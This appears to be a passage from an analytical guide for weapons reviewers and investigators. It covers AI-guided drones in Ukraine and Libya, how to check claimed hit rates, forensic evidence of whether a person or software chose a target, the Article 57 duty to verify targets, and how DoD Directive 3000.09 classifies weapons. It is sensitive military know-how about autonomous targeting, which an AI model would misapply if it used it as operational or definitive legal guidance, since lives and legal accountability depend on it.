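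The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone that had much the same equipment and reportedly selected its own targets and struck without needing an operator's approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in the spring of 2025, in groups of two to six. If they were V2Us, the same model could attack with or without a person choosing the target.

Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* considers it very achievable for such a drone to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look so different from anything else it is likely to see. But both armies also rely on civilian vehicles near the front, which a drone would struggle to identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in. A search that works well against tanks could therefore endanger civilians on a road where troops and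 residents drive the same kinds of van.

In 2026, investigators found a similar computer and camera in a Molniya, a cheaper Russian drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said it had "only a camera and a computer", according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*. He concluded that navigation, target acquisition and attack "will become fully autonomous". If the drone had no radio link, nobody could have redirected it in flight. Its software still may not have searched for a target, because someone could have given it a fixed one before take-off.

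A drone can also use a camera and computer for the much simpler task of navigation. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones can compare the ground below with stored images to find their way when Ukraine jams satellite navigation. A drone can do this all the way to a power station that a planner chose the previous day.

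#### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, says the drone that killed them was guided "entirely" by an experimental AI system. This is independent reporting on a specific strike and the deaths it caused, so it is much stronger evidence than a developer's recollection.

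"Guided entirely by AI" could describe two different attacks. A person might have chosen the petrol station on a map and left the drone to fly there by itself. Or the drone's software might have chosen the target, by searching the area and matching something at the station to a target profile. Evidence that could distinguish the two includes the drone's mission file and the classes of object its software could recognise.

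Human preparation doesn't show whether a human chose the target. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map people had drawn, but a map can specify where a drone looks without specifying which object it hits.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

Many people have heard that a Turkish drone called the Kargu-2 hunted soldiers by itself in Libya in 2020. The claim comes from United Nations (2021), a report by a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on the country. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces and supply convoys. These systems, it said, "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

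The panel did not describe a particular Kargu-2 attack, with a date, place or victim. Its use of "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone hit a particular convoy. Even if the Kargu-2 could attack "without requiring data connectivity", its operators may have had a link during an attack or already marked the target. The word "find" suggests that the drone was able to search for targets, but doesn't establish that it searched for one in Libya.

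The sourcing is also hard to trace. A single footnote to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, UN mission reporting, two published analyses, the panel's own work and social media commentary. It doesn't connect any of them to the Kargu-2, and the annex on the drone is only an infographic. By contrast, the same report's evidence on a January 2020 air strike on a military academy in Tripoli includes a reproduced Libyan technical report that identified a laser-guided missile from its fragments.

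Reporters and lawyers noticed the gap at the time. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether the attack killed any soldiers, though the panel implied that it probably had. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) described it as a "possible use" of autonomous weapons. According to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, the manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, though it had an obvious interest in doing so.

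*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the passage and has helped it reach a wide audience. A reviewer can cite the passage as evidence that a UN panel believed forces in Libya had used such weapons, but not as a confirmed case of a drone choosing and killing a person.

### How many drones, and from how far away?

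Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to CSIS, out of nearly 2 million drones of all kinds (about 0.5%). Bondar cautioned that the real total might be much higher, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The company NORDA Dynamics alone had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software to drone manufacturers by autumn 2024. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report, says it had delivered more than 10,000 of them. With NORDA's software, the pilot selects the target on video and the drone completes the flight.

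Breaking Defense also reported Bondar's estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. No official goal was public. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

Use has grown since then. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) reported in September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets, a US-developed strike drone, in three months, or roughly 110 a day. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, says drones of this type have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and use AI to home in on targets "semi-autonomously". The launch figure doesn't show how many Hornets used that guidance, or how many had lost contact with an operator before using it.

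These totals count different things (software sold, drones bought and drones launched), so they can't simply be added together. They also mostly cover guidance that steers a drone to its target, so it would be misleading to cite them as numbers of drones that search for targets by themselves. Euromaidan Press' April 2026 overview, *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, still described fully autonomous attack as something both sides were approaching.

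Reported lock-on distances vary widely. CSIS says target recognition has improved from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. But the Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. A pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press also called the technology "raw, unfinished tech" and said it struggled with vehicles driving over uneven ground.

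Some of this disagreement may come from differences between drones. The same manufacturer said terminal guidance worked normally on fixed-wing drones, which fly further, but poorly on the small quadcopters used at the front. The technology may also have improved, as Trench Art argues in a later account of its widespread adoption in Ukrainian drone units. Until a manufacturer supplies test results for the actual camera, a reviewer should treat the figure of 1 or 2 kilometres as a claim about good conditions.

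### Where the 70 to 80 per cent hit rate comes from

Articles about these drones often say that AI raises their hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The source is the CSIS study, in which "multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed" that the figures were correct. The figures are a shared estimate by people who use or sell the technology, and the study doesn't report a trial or a count of flights.

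In July 2024, a Ukrainian official gave Reuters a similar number as a forecast. The official said that most FPV units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time and that new pilots might manage only 10%, but predicted that AI could achieve about 80%. By October 2025, Kirichenko (2025) was describing a rise from 30–50% to around 80% as having already happened.

| Source | Without AI | With AI | Basis for the AI figure |
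|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor (Reuters) | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | One official's prediction |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Agreement among interviewees |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | Stated as a result |

The size of the improvement depends on the initial success rate. CSIS says drones become three to four times more likely to succeed, but going from 10–20% to 70–80% would be a 3.5- to 8-fold increase. In the same study, CSIS says highly skilled operators succeed 30–50% of the time. For them, reaching 70–80% would be a 1.4- to 2.7-fold increase.

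The hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose 100 drones take off, 50 get close enough to lock on, and 40 hit. The hit rate is 80% among the drones that locked on but 40% among all those that took off. Comparing the 80% with an ordinary drone's success rate per flight would exaggerate the benefit of the software.

Some hits are hard to verify. NORDA's chief operating officer told Reuters that the company couldn't always confirm strikes visually because jammers surround the most valuable targets. He was sure of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supply targets. The AI guidance may well help a great deal. A pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* said he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it.

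Even an accurate hit rate would not show how often these drones hit the object a person chose. CSIS says current systems aim for a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone probably hits the tank or trench but not a precise point on it. As with Javelin, the reviewer needs results that count only hits on the marked object. For these drones, the results need to come from trials in which testers cut the link at a known distance.

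### Telling the functions apart after a strike

The wreckage may look the same whether the operator marked the object, picked one that the software proposed, or sent the drone to search. When The Fourth Law spoke to CSIS, it was testing automatic targeting designed to run on very cheap hardware, so a later version of a drone might be able to search with little visible change. A change in settings could also remove the confirmation step from a drone that previously required it.

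Investigators should start with the communications equipment. A drone that never had a radio, modem or fibre-optic cable can't have sent live video to an operator, so the operator can't have marked or picked a target in flight. But an explosion can destroy or scatter an antenna, so investigators should also look for its mount, cables and connectors. If a modem is present, a person could have been in control, but might not have been. For the V2U, which has a SIM card, the mobile network's records might show when the drone last exchanged data.

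The software and logs are more useful, if investigators can read them.

| Evidence | Operator marks the object | Operator picks a proposal | Drone searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands before the attack | A mark at a point on the video | A software detection, then a command to accept it | A detection, then an attack with no command |
| Software on the drone | A tracker is enough | A tracker and a list of recognisable classes | The same, plus a rule for choosing between matches |
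| Mission file | May contain only a route | May list classes to propose | Area or route, and classes it may attack |
| Video link | Works until at least the mark | Works until at least the acceptance | Not needed |

No single row is conclusive. A drone might have search software that the crew never turned on, and a mission file might list target classes even though a person marked the target by hand. The sequence of commands is the best evidence, but half of it may be on the ground, so investigators should ask for the operator's recorded video and the control station's log as well as anything left on the drone. The ground records are especially important because Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, and investigators may be unable to read the drone's memory without the maker's help.

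Suppose the records show that the software detected a van at 10:14:02 and the operator accepted it at 10:14:05. The last picture reached the operator at 10:14:11, and the drone hit at 10:14:19. If the video was delayed by two seconds, that picture showed the scene at 10:14:09, ten seconds before impact. The investigator can use the video up to that point to judge what the operator could have recognised, and can check the control software to find out whether the operator could still have moved the lock. For the last ten seconds, only the drone's own record, or video from another drone, can show whether the attacking drone stayed on the same van.

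The settings for a lost link or a lost target deserve particular attention. A drone might continue towards the object, abort, or look for another match. If it looks for another match, it could attack a target that the operator did not choose.

Flight path is weaker evidence, because when a drone circles for ten minutes and then dives, either its software or its pilot might have been searching for a target. If investigators have only a wreck containing a modem, a tracker and a list of target classes, they should report that any of the three functions could have produced the strike.

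## Applying the legal duty to verify the target

Whoever picks an object for attack also has a legal duty to check what it is. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects, and that no other rule in the Protocol protects them. Sari notes that the duty is also part of customary international law, which applies to states that haven't joined the treaty, such as the United States.

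An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank or warship qualifies by its nature. A hotel qualifies by its use while troops are staying in it, but normally not after they leave.

Verifying an object is different from choosing it. A pilot who marks a bus on the screen without checking what it is has chosen the bus and probably broken the duty to verify. A commander who sends a drone to search an empty desert for tanks may have met that duty without choosing any particular tank, although lawyers disagree about how.

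### How much checking is enough?

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A commander may, for instance, weigh the danger to a reconnaissance team or a shortage of surveillance drones. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective, because they thought an absolute duty was unrealistic. A crew that did everything feasible therefore hasn't broken this article even if it hit a bus. Guessing may break the article, even when the target turns out to be a tank.

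States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, Britain gives an object the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief. A commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, calls for attackers to get more information even when they have only slight doubt, a standard many lawyers consider unworkable. Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage at stake and the harm a mistake would cause.

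A reviewer should ask which of these standards the weapon's confidence threshold is supposed to meet. A threshold of 0.9 has no legal meaning until tests show how often matches with that score are correct in the kind of place where forces will use the weapon.

Britain's military manual places the duty on anyone who has any discretion over how to carry out an attack, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative.

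### The four parts of verification

Sari divides the duty into four parts. Suppose a patrol reports a mobile rocket launcher in an orchard:

- **Gathering information:** The attackers collect what they can about the object and its surroundings, for example by sending a drone to film the orchard.
- **Assessing reliability:** They judge how far to trust that information. The patrol may have seen the vehicle from a kilometre away, and the film may be six hours old.
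- **Legal characterisation:** They decide whether the object, as they understand it, is a military objective. An enemy rocket launcher is one by nature.
- **Individuation:** They confirm that the object they are about to attack is the one they checked.

The last part matters because the duty covers particular objects, not classes of objects. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a shorter version of the argument, points out that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van.

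Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar approach in the Dragomir Milošević case. They rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones in which they took place, and required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants, and between civilian and military objects. A commander therefore can't verify everything in an area just by declaring the area military.

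Verification also has to stay current until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Norway's manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. By the same reasoning, if a tracker loses a truck behind a building, the operator's earlier check doesn't cover whichever truck comes out.

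### Applying the four parts to three kinds of shot

The table shows who can carry out each part and when.

| Part | Lock before launch | LOAL shot at a known object | Search for any member of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People, before release | People, before release | People study the class and area; the weapon's sensors examine each object |
| Assessing reliability | People, before release | People, before release | People set the required match; software scores each object |
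| Legal characterisation | People, for this object | People, for this object | People, for the class |
| Individuation | People, before release | People, before release, if the seeker can be relied on to find the same object | Software, in flight |

With a lock before launch, the crew can study a tank, decide that it is an enemy tank, and check that the seeker is tracking that tank. The crew can complete all four parts before anyone fires. The log may still show that the crew skipped one, for instance by locking onto a vehicle that nobody had recognised.

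Sari treats a LOAL shot at a known object in the same way, because a person has already picked the target and the missile only has to reach it. He cites a US paper on the subject, which says that the operator generally fires expecting the weapon to find and lock onto the intended target. In a footnote, he adds that the attack starts to become a class search if the crew widens the settings to let the seeker lock onto any member of a class within a search area.

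Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, describes a similar distinction in alliance planning. Some targets are specific, such as "enemy vehicle X at location Y". Others belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and need further work before anyone can nominate a particular one for attack. A reviewer can check which kind the attack order contains. An order to destroy "the launcher in the orchard" supports a finding that people singled out the target, but an order to destroy "launchers in the valley" does not.

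### Who does what with the Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and software can divide the work of verification in a search.

The Harpy flies to an area chosen before launch and circles while searching for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, then dives at a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

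People finish the legal classification before launch, when they decide that active enemy air-defence radars are military objectives. They also build the library of radar signals and set how closely a signal must match it. In flight, the Harpy gathers information about the signals it receives, assesses how well each one matches, and singles out the radar it attacks.

Sari considers the weapon's share of the work modest because the Harpy recognises its target by the feature that defines the class, a hostile radar signal. This argument is good for distinguishing a radar from a bus but weaker for establishing whose radar it is, since two countries may own the same model. The signal also doesn't reveal whether the radar is next to a clinic. People have to deal with both risks when they choose the area.

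With the SPICE-250, a person can complete all four parts before release if the pilot allocates a particular target to each bomb. Sari then imagines a broader use, where the bomb searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. People still choose and approve the classes of target, but the software finds individual objects, ranks them, selects one and tracks it to impact.

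This gives the software a larger part in verification than it has in the Harpy. The bomb's camera can't observe whether a vehicle is a military objective, so the software relies on visual features that usually go with one, such as the shape of a gun barrel. It also has to track the same vehicle from detection to impact. If the software could change its target profile as it learned, it might alter the class of target that people had approved. Rafael describes the learning as taking place before the strike, so a reviewer should ask whether the profile is fixed at release.

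The broader use Sari describes is a thought experiment based on the bomb's advertised features, so an investigator shouldn't cite it as evidence that a SPICE-250 has ever searched for targets this way.

### The ICRC's case for deciding by activation

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as "locking on" to targets that people have already defined. The dispute with Sari is therefore about weapons that search for targets, not about every missile that locks on after launch.

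The argument starts from the premise that the laws of war impose duties on people. People must therefore decide whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Machines can do technical tasks, but people can't delegate that decision to them. Once someone activates a weapon of this kind, nobody intervenes before it strikes, so any human decision must be made by the time it is activated.

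The ICRC therefore treats the attack as starting at activation. It compares this with the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine, although it may explode much later. On this view, a commander who activates a weapon must be satisfied that any strike it could make while active will be lawful, whatever triggers the strike and wherever in the area it occurs. The commander must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

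The ICRC argues that nobody could make such an assessment without tight limits on the weapon and its use. It wants a new treaty that would:

- ban weapons whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain;
- ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people;
- allow the remaining weapons to attack only military objectives by nature;
- limit how long they operate, how large an area they cover and how many attacks they make;
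- restrict them to situations where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- require human supervision and a way to intervene and switch the weapon off, as far as feasible, or otherwise a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

Limiting targets to military objectives by nature is meant to keep the commander's assessment valid until the strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for states to restore this limit to the draft negotiating text. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. If a commander approves the bus as a target while it carries soldiers, that assessment could be wrong by the time of the strike. A warship is much less likely to change status.

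The ICRC describes these proposals as additional to existing law, but it also argues that a rigorous weapon review should already lead to many of the same limits. A reviewer who applies one of the proposed limits should explain which existing rule requires it for the weapon in question, since a breach of the proposed treaty isn't in itself a breach of current law.

### Sari's reply

Sari argues that a commander who activates a Harpy can decide that hostile radars are military objectives, but can't confirm that the radar the weapon will attack is one of them, because nobody yet knows which radar that will be. The duty to verify therefore remains unfinished after activation, and the weapon has to complete it.

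He also doubts that technical tasks can be separated from legal ones. When a seeker collects signals and scores them against a library, it does the information gathering and reliability assessment that Article 57 requires. If people may never delegate any legal part of verification, and the specific target can only be picked out in flight, then no weapon that selects its own target could be lawful. The ICRC doesn't accept that conclusion, since it wants to restrict many of these weapons rather than ban them all.

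Sari argues that Article 57 does not require people to perform every step of verification. The test is whether the machine can perform a step well enough to satisfy the duty of the people who sent it. If people could feasibly do the work more reliably, they generally must. But if waiting for a person would lose the military advantage and the machine is reliable enough, he would allow it to perform all four parts.

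He applies the same reasoning to proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. He argues that a commander can't weigh the harm from hitting a radar before knowing where the radar is and what surrounds it.

### Which argument holds up?

The strength of Sari's reply depends on what the commander knows about the area. Suppose surveillance aircraft have found three enemy radars in a desert, analysts have verified each one, and nothing else there could match the Harpy's library. A commander who launches a Harpy doesn't know which radar it will hit, but has verified every possible target. The ICRC's approach works in this case, because verification can be complete at activation even though nobody has chosen among the three radars.

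If the commander expects enemy radars in the area but hasn't found any, the commander can only predict that anything the Harpy matches will be an enemy radar. That prediction may be very good, but it doesn't verify a particular object. Sari is right that telling one object from another happens partly in flight.

He is less convincing when he accuses the ICRC of contradicting itself. In the Lieber Institute version of his argument, he points out that the ICRC rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance, yet asks commanders to do much the same at activation. But the ICRC makes an exception "to some extent" for military objectives by nature, and these are the only targets it would allow, so the contradiction mostly disappears within its proposed limits.

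People could also use such weapons while making the legal decisions themselves, rather than delegating those decisions or banning every such weapon. Roorda argues that the law doesn't require a weapon to distinguish soldiers from civilians by itself, but requires people to decide when and where a weapon with known abilities can be used lawfully. Trumbull, writing for the Lieber Institute, likewise argues that legal duties can't be delegated to machines, but that uncertainty about which object a weapon will hit doesn't automatically make the attack unlawful. On this view, the commander makes a legal judgement about the risk, and the software carries out that judgement when it matches a target.

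Sari would count the same match as part of verification, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the software's work. Either description requires evidence of how often the software is wrong. In the radar tests described earlier, even the best method was usually wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. A weapon that performed like that couldn't complete verification under Sari's account, and under the ICRC's account its commander couldn't predict its strikes.

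Proportionality can be tested in the same way. Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It might hit one in an open field or one driving through a town. As Sari says, the commander can't calculate the harm from a strike whose location is unknown. But the commander can exclude the town from the search area, which makes serious civilian harm much less likely. If the town has to stay in the area, an estimate made at activation is a poor substitute for looking at what is around the tank.

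The two positions differ most in practice when software is demonstrably reliable and civilians are nearby. Sari would allow some of those attacks, while the ICRC's proposed treaty would prohibit them. Neither position supports the claim that a person chose the individual object when the weapon searches for its own target. The ICRC writes that users "do not choose, and likely will not know" what will trigger a strike, and Sari says the weapon singles out the individual object.

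### When the seeker may take a neighbour

The harder case for a reviewer is a LOAL shot at a known object with something similar close by. Suppose an officer verifies an enemy frigate and fires a missile at it, but a ferry is also in the acquisition basket. In the earlier worked example, the seeker had only a 50% chance of locking onto the right ship ten minutes after the last sighting. The reviewer must decide whether verifying the frigate was enough to satisfy the legal duty.

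Article 57 refers to the objectives "to be attacked", which could mean the objects that the attacker intends to hit. On that reading, the officer met the verification duty by checking the frigate. Other rules would still protect the ferry, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duty to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. This reading makes sense for ordinary misses, since nobody would argue that a gunner who verified a bunker should also have verified the field where the shell landed.

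But Sari's fourth part is harder to satisfy. It requires the attacker to confirm that the verified object is the one "against which force will in fact be directed". An officer who knows that the missile is as likely to lock onto another ship as onto the frigate can't confirm that. A missed shell is also a poor comparison, because a seeker that locks onto the ferry will steer the missile into it as accurately as it would have steered it into the frigate.

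The stricter reading is better for a seeker that could accept several objects. Otherwise an attacker could meet the duty to verify by studying one ship carefully and then firing a missile that picks a target at random. Sari doesn't discuss this case, and the article doesn't settle it. But a LOAL shot should be treated like a lock before launch only if the crew has good reason to expect the seeker to select the object they checked.

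The other rules often lead to the same result. The ICRC considers activating an autonomous weapon against troop carriers an indiscriminate attack when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It takes the same view when users don't know whether anything else could trigger the weapon. Its paper doesn't cover missiles that only lock onto a target people have defined, but the ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to every weapon. The ICRC also cites GPS-guided and laser-guided munitions as examples of why users need to understand how a weapon's guidance works and what could mislead it.

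A reviewer can test the shot by listing everything in the basket that the seeker might accept.

| What else the seeker might accept | Was verifying the intended object enough? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, if the crew had current grounds for believing this |
| Other objects the crew has also verified as military | The crew has checked every possible target, but may not have chosen the one the missile hits |
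| A known civilian object | No, unless tests in similar conditions show that the seeker reliably rejects it |
| Objects nobody has checked | Usually no, especially if the crew could have checked them or waited |

The law sets no percentage for "reliably", and even good odds may not be enough if the crew could easily have improved them. If a patrol aircraft could have reported the frigate's current position without much danger or delay, a crew that fired on the ten-minute-old position didn't do everything feasible. If the aircraft would probably have been shot down, the crew has a better argument that it did, but it must still consider waiting for the ferry to leave or using another weapon.

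Any option to attack a secondary target needs its own verification, because the pilot's check of the assigned target doesn't cover a substitute.

An investigator should name the object in any finding about verification, because "the target was verified" may be true of the frigate but false of the ferry that the missile hit.

### Cancelling an attack when an error appears

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if it later becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

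For a weapon in flight, this requires someone to learn about the error and tell a person who can still stop the weapon before impact. An abort button alone is not enough. If a surveillance drone shows children getting out of a truck but its crew can't reach the missile's operator in time, the operator will have no reason to press the button.

The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons need to let users monitor the situation and switch them off in time. Where that isn't possible, the ICRC calls for a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

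These mechanisms limit how long a weapon stays dangerous, but they don't necessarily correct a mistake. If a commander learns after 20 minutes that a search area contains a convoy of refugees, a self-destruct timer set for 60 minutes leaves the refugees at risk for another 40. The Harpy aborts automatically when the radar stops transmitting, but not when an ambulance parks beside a radar that is still on. A reviewer should ask exactly what triggers each abort and test it against likely errors.

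Sari describes three ways to handle legal questions that arise after activation:

1. The weapon can return the decision to a person, with enough sensor data to make it. This slows the attack and requires a working link.
2. The software can make the assessment itself, but lawyers widely agree that current systems can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage.
3. The weapon can break off whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians or civilian objects. This demands less of the software, but the weapon will abandon many attacks that a person might have found lawful.

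The first option isn't available for a missile with no data link. That doesn't make the missile unlawful, because the duty requires only what is feasible, and nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But it makes the decisions before launch more important. The ICRC argues that attackers can't use their choice of weapon to excuse a missing precaution. If they could feasibly have used a weapon that allowed a person to intervene and reduce civilian harm, the rules on precautions may have required them to choose it.

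This matters more on longer flights. Little is likely to change during a 12-second missile flight, provided the crew was watching the target when it fired. Sari cites a search time of two and a half hours for the Harpy, during which a convoy could enter the area, stop and leave. For a long flight without a link, the reviewer should expect a smaller search area, recent information about civilians, and evidence that the target's status is unlikely to change.

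After a strike, the investigator should compare each warning's arrival time with the launch time. Suppose a missile with no link leaves the aircraft at 10:06 and hits a truck at 10:09. If the crew's headquarters learned at 10:04 that the truck was carrying food aid, someone had two minutes to stop the launch, and the missile's lack of a link does not excuse the failure to do so. If the report arrived at 10:07, nobody could have cancelled the attack. The investigator should then ask why the crew used a missile that nobody could redirect, and whether a feasible check before 10:06 would have revealed the truck's cargo.

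## Deciding whether US policy counts the weapon as autonomous

An American reviewer must also classify the guided weapon as autonomous, semi-autonomous or outside the policy under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The class does not reliably indicate whether a human chose the target, because a weapon can be semi-autonomous even if its seeker picked one tank out of a formation.

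### Which text to apply

The current directive dates from January 2023, and its replacement is overdue. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to issue an update within 90 days and to review the directive every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that this set a deadline of early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use, but a reviewer should first check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer version.

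The memorandum gives little indication of what will change. Trump asked for an update that accounts for rapid advances in AI and respects the chain of command, but he did not mention homing missiles or acquisition baskets. He also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new policy may not be public.

Congress may add rules of its own. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). In late October, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) described Congress as considering at least some safeguards.

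An investigator may need an older version of the directive, because the Pentagon may have approved the weapon years before the strike. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012. A May 2017 update changed only titles and references, so there are two versions to compare.

| Point | 2012 and 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-on after launch (LOAL) | Semi-autonomous if procedures "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the basket | The same |
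| Specific target group | Used without a definition | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks; a class or model does not count |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
| Loss of the radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select a new target | No such rule |
| Weapons with both kinds of mode | Not mentioned | Treated as autonomous when deciding on senior review |

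Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new version did not radically change the policy. For homing missiles this is mostly right, but the new version adds an important definition of "specific target group". Under the 2012 text, a programme manager could have argued that "T-72s in this valley" were a specific target group. The 2023 text excludes "a particular model of tank or aircraft", so an operator who names only the model and the valley has not selected a target.

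The definition sets no limit on a group's size. Four warships sailing together are clearly one group, but forty boats scattered across a strait may not be. A reviewer can ask whether the operator could have said, before launch, that a newly arrived boat was not a member. If every enemy boat that enters the strait automatically joins the group, the operator has selected a class of target and an area rather than a specific group.

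Under the 2012 rule on lost links, a drone could not count as semi-autonomous if its designers let it pick a new target when jamming cut the link. The current text lacks that rule, but the result is probably similar, since a drone intended to search for targets on its own after losing contact has an autonomous mode. The reviewer now has to work that out from the definitions.

The 2023 text also uses "operator" where the older ones used "human operator". The operator still can't be a computer, because the glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Read literally, the definition leaves out a headquarters planner who chose the target days earlier, though the pilot who releases a weapon at that target presumably counts as selecting it.

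### Sorting a weapon

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A reviewer can apply these definitions in five steps:

1. Check that the directive covers the weapon. It leaves out mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser-guided ones.
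2. Establish what an operator selects before the weapon attacks: a particular object, a discrete group, or only a class of target.
3. For a LOAL weapon, find out what the crew's procedures do to keep other objects out of the acquisition basket.
4. List every mode the armed force intends to use, and classify each one.
5. If any mode is autonomous, check the exemptions from senior review. The main one covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people).

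These steps give the following results for some of the weapons described earlier, treating each as a new American proposal.

| Weapon and use | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laser Hellfire, LOAL | Outside the directive | A person guides it with the laser |
| Radar Hellfire fired at a tank the crew has located | Semi-autonomous, if the procedures meet the LOAL clause | An operator selected one tank |
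| CBU-105 dropped on one column of vehicles | Semi-autonomous | The column is a discrete group |
| Drone sent to find trucks along a road | Autonomous, with senior review | "Trucks" is a class |
| Patriot in automatic mode against incoming missiles | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Supervised defence of a base |

The CBU-105's submunitions select individual vehicles from the column, so an investigator can't conclude from the label "semi-autonomous" in the file that a person chose the specific vehicle that was hit.

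The meaning of "select" has been unclear for years. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked of the definition, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The 2012 glossary partly answered this by using the word "determination", which suggests a decision to attack. The 2023 word, "identification", is less clear, because the directive also lets semi-autonomous weapons use software for "identifying potential targets". The intended difference seems to be that software may recognise a ship as a destroyer, but an operator must decide that this destroyer is the one to hit. In a missile's last minute of flight, however, a single calculation may both recognise the ship and select it as the target.

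### What the LOAL clause requires

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly mentions LOAL munitions. They qualify if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that an operator selected every target in the seeker's basket when the seeker activates.

The missile's class therefore depends on how crews use it. Their procedures might set a maximum age for the last sighting, bar them from firing into shipping lanes, or require them to turn the seeker on late. Two navies could buy identical missiles but only one might have procedures that satisfy the clause, so a reviewer needs to see both the specification and the procedures to classify the missile.

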